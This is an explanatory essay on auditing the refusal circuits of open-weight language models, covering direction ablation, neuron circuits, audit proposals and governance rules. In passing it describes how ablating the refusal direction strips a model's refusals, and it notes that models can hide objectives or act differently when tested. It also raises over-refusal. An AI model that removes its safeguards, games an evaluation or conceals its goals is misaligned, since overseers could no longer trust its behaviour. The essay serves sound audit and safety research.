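# Checking the refusal mechanisms of released AI models from published circuit specifications

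## How language models refuse, and what it means to check the mechanism

A language model is a program that continues text. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in its weights, a large set of numbers. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others, such as Alibaba with Qwen and the Allen Institute for AI with Olmo, release them so anyone can download, run and alter the model. One exact set of weights is called a checkpoint. Most checkpoints built for conversation refuse some requests. For example, a user who asks for help hurting someone usually gets only a brief apology.

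A developer could publish a circuit specification along with the model's weights. This is a testable description of the internal parts that make the model refuse. An auditor is any outside party that tests the description on the downloaded checkpoint.

### Inside the model

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers that researchers call the residual stream, and a stack of layers updates it. Within each layer, attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's, so the last token's vector eventually contains some information about the whole request. A feed-forward layer (many papers write "MLP") then works on each token's vector separately. Each of its thousands of neurons computes one number from the vector, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream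 in proportion to that number.

The adding matters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the work of layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_(ℓ−1) is the stream as it arrives and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention heads have made their addition. (The equation leaves out some rescaling between steps.) Follow it through every layer, and the final vector equals the starting one plus whatever each head and neuron added along the way. A researcher can therefore take out one contribution, let the rest of the model run, and see what changes. After the last layer the model turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token on the strength of those scores, and starts again.

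Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, as Barez and colleagues explain. A neuron that matters for refusal may well matter for something else.

### How training teaches refusal

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model does not reliably refuse requests; it learns to do so in later training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from sample conversations, some of which end in a refusal. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies, one marked better than the other, and reinforcement learning rewards good replies as the model produces them.

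Refusals can be a small part of this training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the published recipe for Olmo 3, used 2.1 million examples for fine-tuning and then 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplied 10,957 of the examples (about 0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs.

The whole process still has a large effect. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracked the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its released stages. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning of the conversational version reduced that to 3.0%. The rate rose again with preference optimisation and was 3.9% at the final checkpoint. Because the stages differ in data as well as method, we cannot isolate the effect of any one method from these figures. They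 do show that refusal keeps changing during training, which is one reason to tie a specification to a single checkpoint.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that instruction tuning made attacks on models less successful but also made the models refuse more harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

How a model computes a refusal also depends on how it was trained. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three models to refuse: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on chains of reasoning that justify the safety decision, and preference optimisation. Reasoning-based training produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. The architecture also had an influence, so an auditor can't infer the mechanism from the training method alone.

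A refusal specification may not suit some models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, whose safety training focused on the content of its output. If a model often gives a careful partial answer where another would refuse, a refusal circuit describes only some of its behaviour.

### What counts as a refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 7B IT, a small chat model from Google, to list three benefits of yoga for physical health. It named flexibility, strength and less back pain. Refusing such an ordinary request would have been over-refusal.

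To count refusals over hundreds of replies, an auditor needs a refusal scorer, a rule or model that decides whether each reply is a refusal. Arditi and colleagues searched each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method takes little compute, but it is crude and doesn't show whether a reply makes sense or is harmful, so they added a separate safety score from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content. The two scores can differ. Gibberish, for example, contains no stock phrase and so isn't counted as a refusal, but it doesn't help anyone do anything dangerous. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) also distinguishes refusal from safety. It reports refusals of benign and toxic prompts separately, and notes that the toxic-prompt figure measures refusal behaviour rather than the safety of what the model wrote.

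Another scorer predicts whether a model will refuse before it writes a reply. According to *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026), a chat model's first token largely determines whether it refuses or complies. Refusals tend to open with "I" or "Sorry", and compliant answers with "Sure" or "Here". The paper's logit gap is the average score of the refusal openers minus that of the compliance openers, and a positive gap predicts a refusal. On harmful prompts, across three families of models, the sign of the gap matched what the model went on to write 94 to 100% of the time.

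The gap varies continuously, so it can show that a refusal has weakened before any reply changes. But it is only a proxy for refusal. Many helpful answers also begin with "I", and a gap that matches the model's behavior on harmful prompts may not match it on harmless ones, such as questions about yoga.

### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a set of internal components that researchers say produces a particular behaviour. It may be a detailed map of heads and layers with the connections between them, or just a list. Liu and colleagues list fifty neurons that they consider responsible for the refusal template of Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters.

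The basic tool for testing such a claim is ablation, which means switching off or neutralising a component in order to measure what depends on it. If the behaviour weakens or disappears, the component was necessary. Barez and colleagues put a number on this:

necessity = 1 − (behaviour with the circuit ablated ÷ behaviour with the model intact)

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts, but only 45 after the auditor ablates the circuit. The score is 0.5, so half of the refusals depended on those components.

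A circuit is sufficient if activating or editing it is enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers test this in at least two ways. Barez and colleagues neutralise everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Liu and colleagues leave the rest of the model alone, run it on a benign prompt, and give the named neurons the activations they had on a harmful one. The neurons pass if the model now refuses. This second test is easier to pass because the rest of the network can still contribute to the refusal.

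A necessity score means little without a comparison. Damage a model badly enough anywhere and it may stop producing tidy apologies, along with tidy everything else. So the auditor also runs controls, the same intervention on comparable components that the specification doesn't name. When the effect fails to appear with the controls, the result has specificity. (In the survey by Barez and colleagues, "specificity" refers to a neighbouring check, on whether the ablation leaves other behaviours alone.)

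According to the same survey, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of behavioural variance and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. A publisher who claims all three properties for a circuit is therefore making a strong claim.

### The refusal direction

The best-known finding about refusal, from 2024, concerns a direction in the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between the average internal state on harmful instructions and the average on harmless ones. This difference is a vector, and they call its direction the refusal direction.

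Write r for the direction, scaled to length one, and x for the stream at some point in the computation. The product rᵀx (multiply the matching entries and add them up) measures how much of x lies along r. Ablation subtracts exactly that part:

x′ = x − r(rᵀx)

A two-dimensional example shows how the operation works. Let r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Then rᵀx = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the part of x along r is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r because rᵀx′ = 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The operation doesn't change the part of x at right angles to r, which is why it can be so selective in a space of thousands of dimensions.

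Before any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe replies. Adding it made them refuse 100 harmless instructions. Gemma, for example, declined the yoga question, saying that poses can strain the body. The ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal, and the addition tests whether it is sufficient. Both tests are applied here to a direction instead of a list of components.

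Attention heads and neurons have to write a direction into the residual stream, and Liu and colleagues set out to find neurons that do so for refusal. Barez and colleagues use the refusal direction to warn that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only structure that represents it. Later work has both supported and disputed the 2024 result. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues certified a version of it in five models, while *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different categories of refusal.

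### Three claims that sound alike

Developers routinely state that a model refuses certain prompts, which is a claim about its behaviour. *Olmo 3* (2025), for instance, reports a safety average that combines the share of attacks that failed with scores on other tests, among them XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound alarming. Anyone who can send prompts to the model can check such a figure, but the check is limited because the model may have been trained on the test questions or may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

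Good behaviour scores don't establish that particular components cause a model to refuse. He et al. give an example from outside safety. Three models of one family recall the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer has two members in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the smaller and larger models. The answers don't show this difference, and refusal rates likewise don't show what the refusals depend on.

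Showing that a model is safe takes far more than showing that a specification of its refusal mechanism is accurate. Refusing a request is different from recognising that it is harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, one of several complications it lists for the single-direction account. A prompt written to get round the refusal may therefore succeed while the model still represents the request as harmful. An accurate specification might also reveal a weakness. Nguyen and colleagues consider it a strength when refusal does not depend on a few fragile components, and a short list of neurons that passes every test may show that it does.

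A circuit specification addresses the claim about what causes a model to refuse requests. It assumes that the model does refuse some requests, and it doesn't settle whether the model is safe.

### Why the auditor needs the weights

A customer who uses a model through a chat window can send and receive text but can't ablate a neuron. He et al. illustrate this limit with two tiny artificial networks, one containing feedback loops and the other a simple chain, whose outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way at the moment of response. No number of trials that set the input and read that output can tell the networks apart, but recording from a single internal unit can do so with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

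Released weights make such recordings possible in a real model. Without the publisher's cooperation, the auditor can read any activation, and can rerun the same prompts after ablating the components that the specification names and again after ablating a set of controls. This can take little computing time. Liu and colleagues report that finding and validating a candidate circuit in a model of four billion parameters takes under ten minutes on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so even with full access to the weights, the auditor can test only a sample.

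## Who has proposed publishing refusal circuits, and what current rules ask for

No developer appears to have released a model with a full specification of its refusal circuit. Researchers have proposed parts of the idea, mostly in 2026, but the most direct proposal includes a plan to withhold the key files. Governments ask AI developers for a good deal of evidence, nearly all of it about model outputs and the developers' internal procedures.

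### Documenting an edit

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the most direct proposal in an appendix to *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*. They describe a way to make a model refuse more harmful requests by changing under 5% of its weights. They recommend that anyone releasing such a model document which weights the edit changed (the "mask"), how strong the edit is and which categories of harm it covers. Auditors could then check where the change is and how large it is.

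To find the mask, the researchers run the model twice on each harmful prompt, once with the opening of a refusal appended and once with the opening of a compliant reply. A technique called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) looks at each component of the feed-forward layers' output. It estimates how far the next-token predictions would move if that component took its value from the compliant run. Over N prompts, component u gets the score

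S(u) = (1/N) × Σ |score_i(u)|

where score_i(u) is the estimated effect on prompt i. The researchers rank the components of all layers together and keep the top 15 or 20%. They then fine-tune only the weights belonging to those components, using refusals and a contrasting set of replies, and add the resulting change to the original model. The product is an ordinary checkpoint that needs no extra software to run.

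For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the mask holds 25,395 of 126,976 eligible components, which is a fifth of one type of weight and about 4.5% of the model. This circuit is far larger than the fifty neurons that Liu and colleagues name for Qwen3-4B.

The text is also unclear about what a component is. It ties each one to a column of a weight matrix, which would make it a neuron, and this Llama model has 14,336 neurons per layer. But the count works out to 4,096 components per layer, which is the length of the residual-stream vector, and each position in that vector corresponds to a weight row. An auditor who received only a list of indices could test the wrong parts.

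The edit worked, at least on some topics. On prompts about crime, the original Llama refused 42.2% of harmful requests and 1.2% of harmless ones, while the edited model refused 83.6% and 2.6%. When the researchers trained the same type of weights without the mask, the model refused 86.0% and 15.4%, so here the mask mainly reduced refusals of harmless requests. Results varied widely across six models and five categories. One edited model refused only 14.2% of harmful health prompts, while another refused 92.8% of hate prompts.

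To test whether the mask identifies the components responsible for refusal, the researchers repeated the edit with an inverse mask, made up of the lowest-ranked components. On the crime prompts, this raised Llama's refusal rate to 65.0%, well above where it started. Averaged over the five categories, the real mask outperformed the inverse mask by about 20 percentage points on Llama. On Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, the average advantage was less than 4 points, based on the published figures, and on health prompts the inverse mask produced more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. All of these results come from a single random seed.

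Editing the masked weights is enough to produce more refusals, but editing other weights can also produce them. Testing whether the original model's refusals depended on the masked weights would require ablating those weights in the original model.

The masks for different harm categories overlapped a lot. Kasliwal and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both masks divided by the number in either. The average over pairs of categories was 0.571, compared with about 0.11 for two random masks of this size. This suggests shared mechanisms for refusal, though some of the overlap may come from using the same pool of refusal and compliance openings throughout.

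The release plan conflicts with the recommendation to auditors. The researchers intend to publish their code, evaluation tools and strengthened checkpoints, but they will share the masks and weight changes only with vetted people, because those files could also help someone weaken a model's refusals. Anyone publishing a refusal circuit faces this dilemma. Even an auditor who had the mask would have a description of an edit, which doesn't explain why the original model already refused 42.2% of the harmful crime prompts.

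### A score in place of a circuit

Liu and colleagues make no proposal for developers to publish circuits. They suggest "safety fragility scores", numbers that would indicate how far a model's refusals rest on a small set of neurons, and they recommend their method as a way to audit for that kind of fragility. One candidate score compares two contributions to the refusal signal:

FFN/Skip = |d · f| ÷ |d · h|

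Here f is what the last layer's feed-forward block adds, h is the residual stream entering that layer, and d is the direction that separates the words that open a refusal from those that open compliance. A high ratio means much of the signal arrives late. Across 13 models, the ratio accounted for about 81% of the variation in how much ablation reduced the logit gap.

The ratio can still mislead in a particular case. Llama-3.2-3B had a ratio of 0.62 and Gemma-3-4B had 0.20, yet ablation reduced the gap by 39% in both. A publisher could release such a score without naming any neurons, which would be safer than releasing a full specification but would give an auditor much less to test.

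Even the fifty-neuron circuit falls short of a developer's specification. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found it in a model made by Alibaba, and their appendix lists only the top 20 neurons.

### A pilot for evidence from inside the model

Two of the three researchers behind the weight edit also wrote the most detailed plan for outside checks, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026). Its central argument concerns claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective throughout testing produces the same record as a model that never had one, so testers can't use the record to tell them apart. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, though a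 fragile claim may still be true.

They accept that testing outputs is often enough for narrower matters such as demographic bias or robustness to specified inputs. Refusal is an intermediate case. Internal evidence would mostly help explain a measured refusal rate or judge whether it will hold on other prompts.

The proposal includes three classes of mechanistic evidence, meaning evidence about a model's internal computation. The first is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the residual stream, such as whether a prompt calls for a refusal. A probe can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it. The second is activation patching, a causal test that replaces a component's activation with one from another input and measures the effect. The third compares the model before and after safety training to see whether the probe's direction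 or the circuit emerged during that training.

This last comparison could reject a genuine circuit. When Liu and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, they found that all the weight changes large enough to register were in the attention heads, and none were in the fifty neurons their method had picked out. They infer that these neurons existed before safety training, during which the model learned to route refusal signals through them. An auditor who looked only for new neurons would wrongly conclude that safety training had not created a refusal circuit.

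Seth and Sankarapu set out six terms for their pilot, P1 to P6. They wrote them for closed models, and several change when anyone can download the weights.

| Term | What the pilot requires | With public weights |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | A claim that the model reliably behaves in a certain way in a stated context, which the verifier can settle using prompts it controls | No change |
| P2 | Refusal rates plus all three classes of mechanistic evidence | The auditor also needs the checkpoint from before safety training, which only some publishers release |
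| P3 | Minimum scores that the verifier or another independent body sets in advance | No change |
| P4 | A rerun inside a secure enclave, hardware that keeps the weights and training data sealed | The auditor can use its own machines, though the training data may stay private |
| P5 | A fixed computing budget, for example one day on one Nvidia H100 processor | Others can spend more, so the auditor should report what it spent |
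| P6 | A published report, whether or not the evidence reproduces | Any auditor can publish one |

P1 and P6 would improve almost any audit. The numbers in P3 need more work. The probe must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95, meaning that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one at least 95% of the time. That figure draws on results from probes for deception, and a sensible minimum for refusal might be different. Ablation must have an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations of the "refusal-rate distribution", but the protocol doesn't specify whether that distribution is across prompts, repeated runs or something else. The protocol also doesn't require controls, so a publisher could meet the ablation minimum with an intervention that just damages the model.

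The paper concedes that interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own. It takes seriously the objection that findings about a probe or circuit can be reproduced perfectly and still have little to do with safety in use. A developer could even train a model to have a tidy circuit for auditors to find. The paper therefore proposes a voluntary pilot that requires agreement among three kinds of evidence. It says its position would change substantially if such pilots were no better than good behavioural tests at detecting misaligned models.

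Both researchers work at Lexsi Labs, and they developed the weight edit, which is the kind of tool whose results auditors would accept under their pilot. This gives them a stake in the outcome, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

Current practice is some way behind the pilot. The paper surveys four prominent outside evaluators: the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. All four mainly publish evidence about how models behave, and none routinely supplies reproducible findings about models' internal mechanisms tied to a specific regulatory claim.

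### Stating assumptions and sharing reviews

Other researchers want to change how the field reports its findings. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that an experiment on a model's internals supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions, which papers seldom spell out. (This Liu is not the one behind perturbation probing.) They want each paper to say whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

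They list three assumptions behind activation patching: that the circuit includes all the causal pathways, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway, and that the chosen metric reflects the property of interest. All three apply to refusal. For instance, a publisher who reports a fall in the logit gap assumes that the gap tracks actual refusals on the prompts in question.

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this danger in a 2024 study. Patching what looked like the right direction in a model changed its behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it in the same small subspace. The change in behaviour therefore did not single out the direction that the researchers thought they were testing.

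Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section dedicated to these assumptions. Eight treated a good validation score as a full or partial substitute. But the ten papers were hand-picked, and only one person coded them. A second audit, with two coders and 30 papers, also found no such sections, but this is weak evidence because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't contain them. The coders also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed assumptions at all (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.26). The recommendation doesn't depend on these counts, because readers can't assess a causal claim without knowing its assumptions.

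*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what happens after publication. It describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, and that their methods had made them impossible to compare directly. Much of this checking happens in forum threads and private messages, where it easily gets lost.

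One proposal calls for a shared platform where researchers can post replications, failed replications and criticism at any time. Useful practices would develop into guidelines there, and readers could trace each claim back to the experiments behind it. Early examples of guidelines include running a method on a random model to check that it finds nothing, and reporting the cases where the method fails. The proposal also points out that switching the metric from logits to probabilities can change how components rank in apparent importance, so a list of refusal neurons means little without the metric that produced it.

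Lan and colleagues warn against treating any such guidelines as a definitive checklist or trusting them before researchers have tried them in practice. The platform is also still a proposal.

### Assurance levels for whole companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level.

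The paper recommends AAL-1, which corresponds to the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, defined as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's own claims and look more broadly at company-wide risks. The paper suggests this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

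A test of a refusal circuit does not correspond clearly to a level on this scale. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors examine model internals, along with staff interviews, records of company decision-making and much else. But they caution against judging a whole system by one component studied in isolation, so even a flawless circuit test would not be enough to earn a company a level. Small open models such as Qwen3-4B also probably fall outside their definition of frontier AI.

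One of their principles does carry over well to refusal circuits. Every finding should state the conditions under which it holds and should lapse automatically when those conditions change. The first condition is the exact model checkpoint.

### What the rules require

Seth and Sankarapu coded 21 governance instruments, nearly all from 2019 to early 2026, to see what kind of evidence each relies on. The set includes laws, voluntary standards, a vetoed bill and developers' own safety frameworks. For each instrument, they compared the access needed for the evidence it accepts with the access outside evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They call the shortfall the audit gap.

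The scale of access has five steps. At the first, an evaluator can only query the model. The second adds documentation, and the third, "grey-box" access, adds some internals, such as activations. The fourth, "white-box" access, covers the full weights, the training data and the training process. The fifth is privileged access by a state. Green marks instruments whose claims evaluators can already check, amber marks those whose claims they could check with negotiated access, and red marks those that depend on access not yet available at scale.

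Sixteen of the 21 came out amber and three red. Singapore's AI Verify, which sticks largely to claims that output tests can settle, was part green and part amber, and a UN resolution received no colour. (The text mentions four red rows, apparently because it counts one bill twice.)

A red cell does not mean that a law demands access to a model's internals. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, accepts developers' own tests and documents as evidence. The authors coded it red because they think claims about catastrophic risk would need deeper evidence. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal texts. SB 53 was one of the four, but they write that it has no civil penalties, when the statute allows up to $1 million per violation.

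None of the enacted instruments in the inventory requires a developer to show which internal components cause a behaviour. The inventory classifies only California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as assuming white-box access. Its successor, SB 53, instead requires transparency reports on catastrophic risk and reports of critical incidents within 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest in its wording. Under Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems, overseers should be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output. The article sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation must be, and Seth and Sankarapu note that a visualization of the model's attention would technically satisfy it. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the risks they find.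 Developers can meet these requirements without identifying any neurons. In any case, Qwen3-4B was trained with far less compute than the thresholds in Article 55's regime and in SB 53.

The inventory leaves out California's AB 1405, Illinois's SB 315 and the US federal framework for testing AI models, so its coding doesn't show whether any of them calls for internal evidence.

Open weights fit poorly into the scheme, as the authors acknowledge. The scale assumes that a developer controls who sees the model, but a developer that has published the weights no longer does. In the EU, Article 53 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts openly licensed models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. An auditor of such a model may therefore have all the weights but less documentation. The auditor can run any test of a refusal circuit that they have the resources for, but no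 rule in the inventory requires the publisher to identify the circuit.

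## Writing a circuit specification

A circuit specification must be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the publisher's test and compare results. No standards body has adopted a format for one. The ten fields described here come from published experiments. Researchers either had to settle each field before they could run a test, or left it out and made their result hard to repeat. The fields are the checkpoint, its numerical precision, the chat template and system prompt, the components, the intervention, the prompts, the refusal scorer, the predicted effect, the controls and the scope.

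This much detail helps teams that disagree find the step where their results diverged. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) makes this possible by setting out its audit as five fixed steps, though the audit addresses a different problem, detecting checkpoints from which somebody has removed the refusal direction.

### The model and its settings

A model's name doesn't identify a checkpoint. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) applied one ranking method to base models and to the chat models trained from them, then compared the top 200 neurons in each pair. The two lists shared 17 neurons for Llama-3.2-1B and 28 for Qwen2.5-3B. An auditor who downloaded the wrong model of a pair would be testing mostly the wrong neurons, so this field needs an exact revision and a hash (a short code computed from the weight files).

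Precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. Models are often compressed, or quantised, to fit on smaller machines, and the rounding slightly alters their activations. Liu and colleagues' method runs on models compressed to four bits, but a list found at one precision may not hold at another. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience*, an article on the work of Herring and colleagues, leaves transfer to quantised models for future work. If the specification omits the precision, an auditor who measures a weak effect can't tell whether the circuit is wrong or rounding weakened the effect.

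The chat template is the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message to mark whose turn it is. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Both change the residual stream at the point where the auditor takes a reading. When Qwen3-4B is set to write out its reasoning before it answers, its first token begins that reasoning, so a logit gap measured there would be weak evidence of whether the model will refuse.

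An unreported setting can change a measured refusal rate substantially. Herring and colleagues report refusal rates of both 90% and 43.4% for an unmodified Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the same benchmark of 100 harmful prompts. They attribute the difference to having used fewer prompts to find the neurons, but that search can't affect an unmodified model. Something else must have changed between the runs, perhaps the template, the scorer or the sampling method.

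### The components and the intervention

The list of components must be complete and state what counts as one component, how the layers are numbered and how many components the model has in total. If the publisher names a direction instead, the auditor needs the vector itself, because a direction recomputed on a suspect checkpoint would depend on the checkpoint being tested. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* avoids this problem by estimating directions only on a trusted reference model, from a fixed set of prompts.

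"We ablated the direction" is still too vague, because the predicted effect depends on the layers at which the direction is removed. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) measures the log-odds of refusal, which are positive when refusal is more likely than not. They averaged 4.9 on 64 harmful prompts. Removing the refusal direction at one layer lowered the average to −4.1, and removing it at every layer lowered it to −12.6.

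Researchers can ablate a component by setting its activation to zero, replacing it with its average over many prompts, or swapping in its value from another prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's performance on a small grammar task. The score changed with the type of ablation and with whether the researchers ablated components or the connections between them, and one version gave a median well over 100%.

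### Prompts and scorer

A specification needs two sets of prompts. The publisher uses discovery prompts to find the circuit and held-out prompts, not used in the search, to predict its effect. With the discovery prompts alone, the auditor can confirm only that the circuit fits the examples used to find it. Held-out prompts that nearly copy discovery prompts don't make a fair test either. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports results on splits that keep each group of recordings on one side.

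The choice of refusal scorer can change the measured effect. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) used three labels for replies from Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT: formal refusal, deflection (a change of subject or framing) and neither. On one set of 20 prompts, an ablation changed the split from 65% refusal and 35% deflection to 40% refusal, 50% deflection and 10% neither. An auditor who counted deflection as refusal would report a fall from 100% to 90%, while one who didn't would report a fall from 65% to 40%. Kasliwal and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if either of two classifiers flags it, which can only raise the total. Herring and colleagues found that their keyword scorer sometimes counted repetitive nonsense as refusal.

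If the scorer is a logit gap, the publisher should list every word used to compute it. The audio study fixed its refusal and compliance words before any intervention, then looked up the matching token IDs for each model. It also checked the words against real replies. In Qwen2.5-Omni's saved output, all 300 refusals opened with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I", so "I" was a good sign of refusal, at least for that model.

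### Prediction, controls and scope

A specification should give a number and an interval, because a prediction that says only that "refusal will weaken" can hardly fail. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, for example, reports that restoring one value at each prompt token reversed 94.2% of the drop that an ablation had caused in the log-odds of refusal, with a 95% confidence interval of 90.7 to 97.6%. An auditor who repeated the test carefully and got 70% would have good grounds to object.

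The controls field should specify how to choose the comparison components and how many sets to draw. A publisher should include a circuit for a different behaviour among the controls, because random sets are easy to outperform. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all of its random sets. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used a harder comparison, ablating the circuit for one task and measuring the damage to another. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, one of their two discovery methods produced circuits whose ablation hurt their own task only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit did.

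Scope is the field most likely to change when people restate a result. Liu and colleagues write that their fifty neurons control which refusal template Qwen3-4B uses, and explicitly deny that they determine whether it refuses. A post from their employer's research group, Unit 42's *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, says that a model's "refusal behavior" is in this thin layer, and recommends the company's own filtering product. An auditor testing the broader claim could fail a circuit that does what the paper says.

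### Choosing a unit

A publisher can describe a refusal mechanism as a direction, or as a set of neurons, weight rows, attention heads or learned features. The choice limits what an auditor can test.

With a direction, an auditor can run the subtraction and addition tests from the 2024 work on refusal without knowing which components produced it. However, the direction alone doesn't identify which weights to inspect.

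Each neuron has a fixed location in the model, so an auditor can read, ablate or transplant it. But neurons can account for only part of a refusal. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that a neuron works on a single token's vector, so it can't pick out the harmful word in a request by itself. It must be transforming a signal that other components have already put in the residual stream. The study looks for such neurons by measuring how far each one's output points along the refusal direction.

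Naming attention heads lets an auditor test how information about the request reaches the last token. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that a fairly small subset of heads carried the refusal signal and most contributed little, whether the model refused because a request was harmful or because it lacked the knowledge to answer.

Li and Subramani measured the tradeoffs of specifying a circuit by neurons rather than by attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which are larger units. In Qwen3-4B, they could select from 1,188 heads and blocks or from 350,208 neurons. Across five models, they found a separate circuit for each example of a task and measured the share of its units that recurred in at least half the examples. With one discovery method, the median share was 88.6% for heads and blocks and 3.9% for neurons. But the neuron circuits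 were much more specific to their task. None of the six tasks involved refusal, so these figures don't show how refusal neurons behave, but they give an auditor reason to check whether a published list holds for individual prompts or only on average.

Weight rows invite confusion. In models such as Qwen3-4B, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream h:

a = σ(g · h) × (u · h)

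where g and u are rows from two weight matrices, called the gate and up matrices, and σ is a fixed curve that passes through zero. A column of a third matrix holds the vector that the neuron writes. *SafeNexus* (2026) uses "neuron" for a single gate or up row, so fifty of its neurons could be as few as 25 in the ordinary sense. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, use the word more broadly still, for any output of any weight matrix, including those in attention. The differences affect the test. Setting either g or u to zero silences the neuron, but halving u halves its activation while halving g generally doesn't. Rows do have one advantage: an auditor can compare them between two checkpoints without running a single prompt.

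Learned features come from a second model, trained to re-express a layer's activity as a combination of simpler patterns drawn from a large set, called a dictionary. They are easier to interpret because they can be given labels that an auditor can check against text. For example, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* labels one group of late features in Gemma-2-9B-IT "apologies and expressions of regret". But a feature's number identifies it only within its dictionary, and dictionaries can be large. The one on Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-4B* page, released in August 2025, lists about 164,000 features for a single layer. A specification that uses features must therefore include the dictionary, and an auditor has to allow for the dictionary's errors.

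It makes sense to specify a refusal circuit with both neurons and a direction. The neurons are in the released file, and the direction gives a separate way to check what they write.

### Finding candidate neurons

Ablating every neuron in Qwen3-4B one at a time would take 350,208 runs for each prompt. Researchers instead score all the neurons with a method that takes little compute, then test only the highest-scoring ones.

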